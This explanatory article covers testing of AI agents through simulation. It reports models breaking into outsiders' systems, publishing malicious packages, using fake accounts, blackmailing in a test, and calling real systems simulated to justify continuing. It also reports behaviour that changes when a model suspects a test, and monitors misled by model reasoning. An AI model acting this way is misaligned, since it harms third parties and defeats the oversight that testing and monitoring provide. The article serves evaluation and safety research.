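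Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check than the realism test, and better evidence for the kinds of misbehaviour counted. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding work, the rates were similar to those in the real records, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". The researchers then used the simulator on GPT-5.5 and forecast that it would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, which only records of GPT-5.5's real work could confirm.

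### Single responses, past users and rare failures

The main study replayed one response at a time, so if the new model gives a misleading answer, the replay ends before the user can object, believe it or act on it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but those forecasts were for ChatGPT. An agent that works for hours can build on its own early mistakes, but a replay that starts from the old model's work begins with the old model's mistakes instead. The main sample also left out Codex, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that connects to the models directly, which include much of the work people give to agents.

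Past conversations become less representative as people change what they ask for. WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, is an extreme case. Forecasts based on it for the GPT-5 models were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Outside auditors, who have no access to OpenAI's records, can still use the WildChat forecasts to get a rough idea of which problems are common. The forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64 per cent of comparisons.

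Both the forecast and the check depend on the graders. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both the replay and real use, the two measured rates will agree, but each will be half the true rate. An accurate forecast is therefore evidence that the simulation matches real use in what the graders can detect. Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake, and future models' reasoning may not show the difference.

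Finally, simulation can detect a failure only if it is common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit for its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. With ChatGPT's traffic, a behaviour at that rate would still occur about 12,500 times a day. A new kind of misbehaviour had to be more common to be discovered, at about one in 35,000 responses, because the researchers assumed that their audit would reliably notice only something that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They did not test that assumption thoroughly. The one new misbehaviour they know of in these releases is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, and their audit would have found it before release.

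A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest using rare-event methods, such as importance sampling, to find rarer failures. Those methods can make a rare response to an old conversation easier to find, but they can't reveal a failure that only a new tool or a new kind of request would trigger.

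## How agents behave when they suspect a test or a simulation

By 2015 Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software checked for this pattern in readings such as speed, steering position and air pressure. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

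The laboratory equipment worked correctly, and repeating the tests would only have produced more good results. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between results in the laboratory and on ordinary roads by driving cars with portable instruments on board, and published their measurements in 2014.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code to detect tests, and investigators could look for it. An AI agent may not need such code, because a language model can learn from its training what tests look like and can reason about whether it is in one. Testers therefore need to find out separately whether an agent can tell a test from real use, whether it says so, and whether its behaviour changes. Volkswagen's software recognised tests and changed its behaviour without revealing either, while an agent might say that it is in a test and behave no differently.

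### Recognising a test and saying so

As part of their work on replaying past conversations, Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 distinguished tests from real use. They collected records of the model in real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations and several traditional tests. A separate copy of the model read each complete record and classified it as real use or a test. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for reasoning about how people would oversee or score its work.

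| Source of the record | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

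The copy recognised nearly every test, largely from obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations lack most of these clues because they were written by real users, so the copy rarely mistook them for tests. When it did mistake a real conversation for a test, the user was usually trying out the model informally or wanted help with schoolwork.

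The model mentioned an alignment test much less often than the copy could recognise one. In the tests for cheating, the copy recognised every record as an alignment test, but the model's reasoning mentioned one in only 1.2 per cent of them. Testers who searched only for explicit remarks would have concluded that hardly any of these tests were recognisable. But a copy that is asked directly and shown the whole record may notice things that a model misses during a coding task, so the true rate of awareness during the tests could be anywhere between 1.2 and 100 per cent.

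The 5.38 per cent error rate on real conversations also matters, because real conversations far outnumber tests. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test. A model that judged as well as this copy would identify that test, but would also mistake about 54 real conversations for tests. If it behaved less carefully whenever it suspected a test, most of the conversations affected would be real.

The monitors judged that thoughts about testing or oversight influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays. These measurements don't establish whether its behaviour changed, because the reasoning alone can't show what the model would have done without those thoughts.

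### Better behaviour in a test, worse behaviour in a simulation

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's suspicion that somebody is checking its conduct from its suspicion that nothing it touches is real, because the two bias a test in opposite directions. An agent that expects a check may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates how often it misbehaves. The test may overestimate misbehaviour if the agent thinks its victims are imaginary and behaves worse than usual as a result.

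In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email and an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in an evaluation. The runs were grouped by what the model stated, so other differences between them may account for part of the gap.

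The biases can be large. Suppose an agent does harm in 0.1 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 5 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of test runs and 5 per cent of real runs, the measured rate of harm is 0.59 per cent and the real rate is 4.8 per cent, about eight times higher.

Suppose that another agent does harm in 30 per cent of runs when it treats its surroundings as simulated and in 1 per cent otherwise. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that its models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal use. If this agent treats its surroundings as simulated in 0.76 per cent of real runs and 90 per cent of test runs, its harm rate is 27 per cent in testing and 1.2 per cent in real use.

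Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found signs of both problems when they tested eight recent models. They wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target that earlier attempts had failed to break into, and counted how often a model instead tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The rate was 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

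GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent figure may overstate the rate on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models' figures may instead be too low. These models recognised much more often than Mythos 5 that the challenge was a test of alignment, and AISI could not tell how much of their improvement came from this. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, although it identified the test's purpose in 45 per cent when the researchers asked afterwards.

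The models also differed in their reasons for not attacking. Opus 5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model might overcome those obstacles, so GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5's 1 per cent.

### Real systems that models called simulated

In 2026 several models made the more dangerous mistake of treating real systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a test. After a wider search, Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

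All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt stated which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public models, as is normal when measuring ability. The seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

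| Model | What happened | How the model described its surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's system after its own target became unreachable | Almost always as part of the exercise, never as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, in four runs | As a real company that belonged to the exercise |
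| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | As a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outsider's system after its target shut down | As a sealed copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up as soon as it found that the task was impossible, and it tried seven more times later, but a fault in the test software stopped the command for giving up from working. The incident was therefore partly a failure of the test environment, although the model still chose to attack somebody else's machine.

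A fifth case came from UK AISI, where Järviniemi and colleagues work. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In this case AISI had deliberately provided internet access, a practice it has since ended, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. It referred to the people it targeted as "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the researchers were not yet sure to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

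### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. On this view, the models treated real systems as simulated because they believed, "arguably reasonably", what the prompt told them. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three models it had by then found to be involved, stopped when it recognised a real company.

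By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also misbehaved in two ways, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. They had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had been willing to risk harm for a narrow task. Anthropic acknowledged that its first account had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

One reason for the change was a comparison of how Mythos 5 judged the same evidence in different settings. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool reply from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the replies to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly treated the reply as a sign of a real system after about 1 per cent of its actions. It treated the reply as part of the simulation after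 72 per cent and did not address the question after 27 per cent.

This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had not read a prompt that denied internet access, and they had to answer a direct question, while the original model could just keep working. Some trust in the prompt was also reasonable. An agent that starts out 99 per cent sure it is in a simulation should not change its mind at the first realistic web page. But if each new piece of evidence were twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven independent pieces would multiply the odds of the real internet by 128, making it slightly more likely than a simulation. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. Its evidence was not independent, since one elaborate simulation could explain much of it, but the model never tested that explanation systematically.

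Mythos 5's answers at different points in the run are better evidence of bias, because the researchers asked about real-world effects each time. Soon after it settled on its plan, the model acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. This fell to about 15 per cent by the 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, even though it had seen many more signs of a real internet by then. The figure rose to about 40 per cent after the software replaced the long history with a summary, which suggests that the model's accumulated work was influencing its judgement.

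When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm in a note described as private (27 per cent, compared with 13). Tools that interpret a model's internal activity showed some signs of doubt that it had not expressed, but Anthropic regards these as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations.

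METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the incident period. AISI is also sharing the records of its own incident with METR.

### Experiments that edited the evidence

The researchers also tested whether better evidence would have changed what the models did. They restarted each run from a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and counted how often it still took the harmful step. In the longer restarts, another Claude model wrote the tool replies, so nothing reached the real internet.

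When Mythos 5 saw stronger signs of a real internet just before it committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45 per cent of runs, the same as before. When it was told plainly that the host was live on the public internet, it never continued with the original method, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

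Permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour more than realism did, which makes sense because the model already accepted that the company was real. It touched the company's systems in 69 per cent of runs, and in 67 per cent when given evidence that the company had existed for years. A notice forbidding access reduced the share to 23 per cent, and most of those runs only read data. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

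The internal research model's decision to stop was lucky. When the researchers replayed the moment when it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It stopped in every run when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none when they inserted a statement that the situation was simulated.

Instructions also quickly became less effective. A reminder to stay within the named targets made Mythos 5 stop at once in 90 per cent of runs when the model had just read it, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since. Testers who check only the first action after an instruction could therefore overestimate how well the instruction works over a run of several hundred actions.

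Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what a model said and what it did in edited versions of the AISI incident. Long runs produce more text than a model can handle, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, stating or implying that the owner of the software project was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Once about four had been added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate above about 89 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 runs out of 25.

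Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

These experiments cast doubt on correcting a simulated failure rate by discarding the runs in which the agent saw through the simulation. That correction assumes, as did the example with harm rates of 30 and 1 per cent, that an agent's belief about its surroundings determines its behaviour. But Mythos 5 often behaved the same way when its stated belief changed, and it seems to have adopted the belief that it was in a simulation partly because this allowed it to continue the task. Discarding the runs in which it stated that belief would then remove many of those in which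 it was most determined to finish, and make it look safer than it is.

The edited runs were themselves simulations, so a model that noticed this could have had good reason to ignore a clarification about real people. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of these runs because the model so often suspected a simulation. The restarts also began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so they are better evidence of whether a model will change course than of how often it would go wrong in the first place.

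### Replicating the incidents in simulation

Anthropic built new hacking exercises on a simulated internet that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Another AI model ran the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82 per cent of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the difference between the two newer models is too small to distinguish them, but both did clearly better than Mythos 5.

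In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had stated that its situation was at least partly fake. Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. This reasoning was false in the original incident but true in the replication. In the replication it was also sometimes well founded, because a language model had written the supposed people's messages and they could sound machine-written.

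The replication therefore can't show whether a model correctly noticed a poor simulation or would also call the real internet a simulation. Newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and did less harm when they reached that conclusion. These are improvements, but they don't show how often models would reach it in real surroundings.

The rates also depend heavily on the design of the test. In AISI's 100 challenges, which named a permitted target, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 1 per cent of runs or fewer, compared with roughly 30 per cent for severe harm in Anthropic's exercises. Part of the difference comes from Anthropic's broader definition of harm, which includes faking an identity. In real surroundings, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected outsiders in 9 of its 43 AISI runs, or 21 per cent. The task differed from those in both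 simulations, so this rate doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap. The 82 per cent result comes from one deliberately difficult exercise and should be read with that in mind.

### Testing conduct that depends on real surroundings

To learn how an agent treats real people, testers need it to believe that the people it deals with are real. If they test it on real people, its mistakes do real harm, as happened in AISI's test. A simulation avoids this harm, but an agent that recognizes the simulation may not behave as it would in real use.

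More realistic simulations help, but they have a drawback that aerospace simulators don't. An agent that has met many convincing simulations has some reason to think that its next real task is also simulated. Anthropic suspects that training has this effect, because many of its training environments are simulated. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was simulated. The website was in fact simulated.

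One response is to contain the agent better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to seal the environment, check the seal before every evaluation, and have a monitor end any run that leaves the permitted scope. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access"). Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved by permitted means, because agents otherwise look for other means.

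These rules would probably have prevented the incidents, but they also remove the conditions that revealed the problem. Real users give vague instructions, and real services fail mid-task. Before July, Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution. It has since added such exercises to its pre-release tests. Testers need both clear exercises that follow the rules and confusing ones that run inside a sealed simulation.

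Another approach is to require an agent to behave well whether or not it thinks its environment is real. Testers could vary the signs of realism at random across many runs and compare the rates of harm. A low rate at every level of realism would be some evidence that the agent meets this requirement. The rate must be low as well as steady, because Mythos 5's rate barely changed in several of these experiments but was high throughout. Testers could also count how often an agent stops when it can't tell whether a target is real. When its instructions included a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the internal research model gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target.

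Until such tests exist, bad results deserve more weight than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models have also said this while attacking real people. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised an alignment test.

Regulators dealt with cheating like Volkswagen's by measuring emissions on the road. They could let the failure happen because a car that pollutes for an afternoon does little damage. Developers can do the same with an agent's milder failures, such as not asking for permission. For severe failures, they need a monitor that blocks the action before it happens, but the agent's false belief about its surroundings can mislead the monitor too. When Anthropic tried an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of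 the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. In the internal research model's case, however, the monitor detected the attack from the reasoning and flagged nothing without it, so a developer would have to check the actions both with and without the reasoning.
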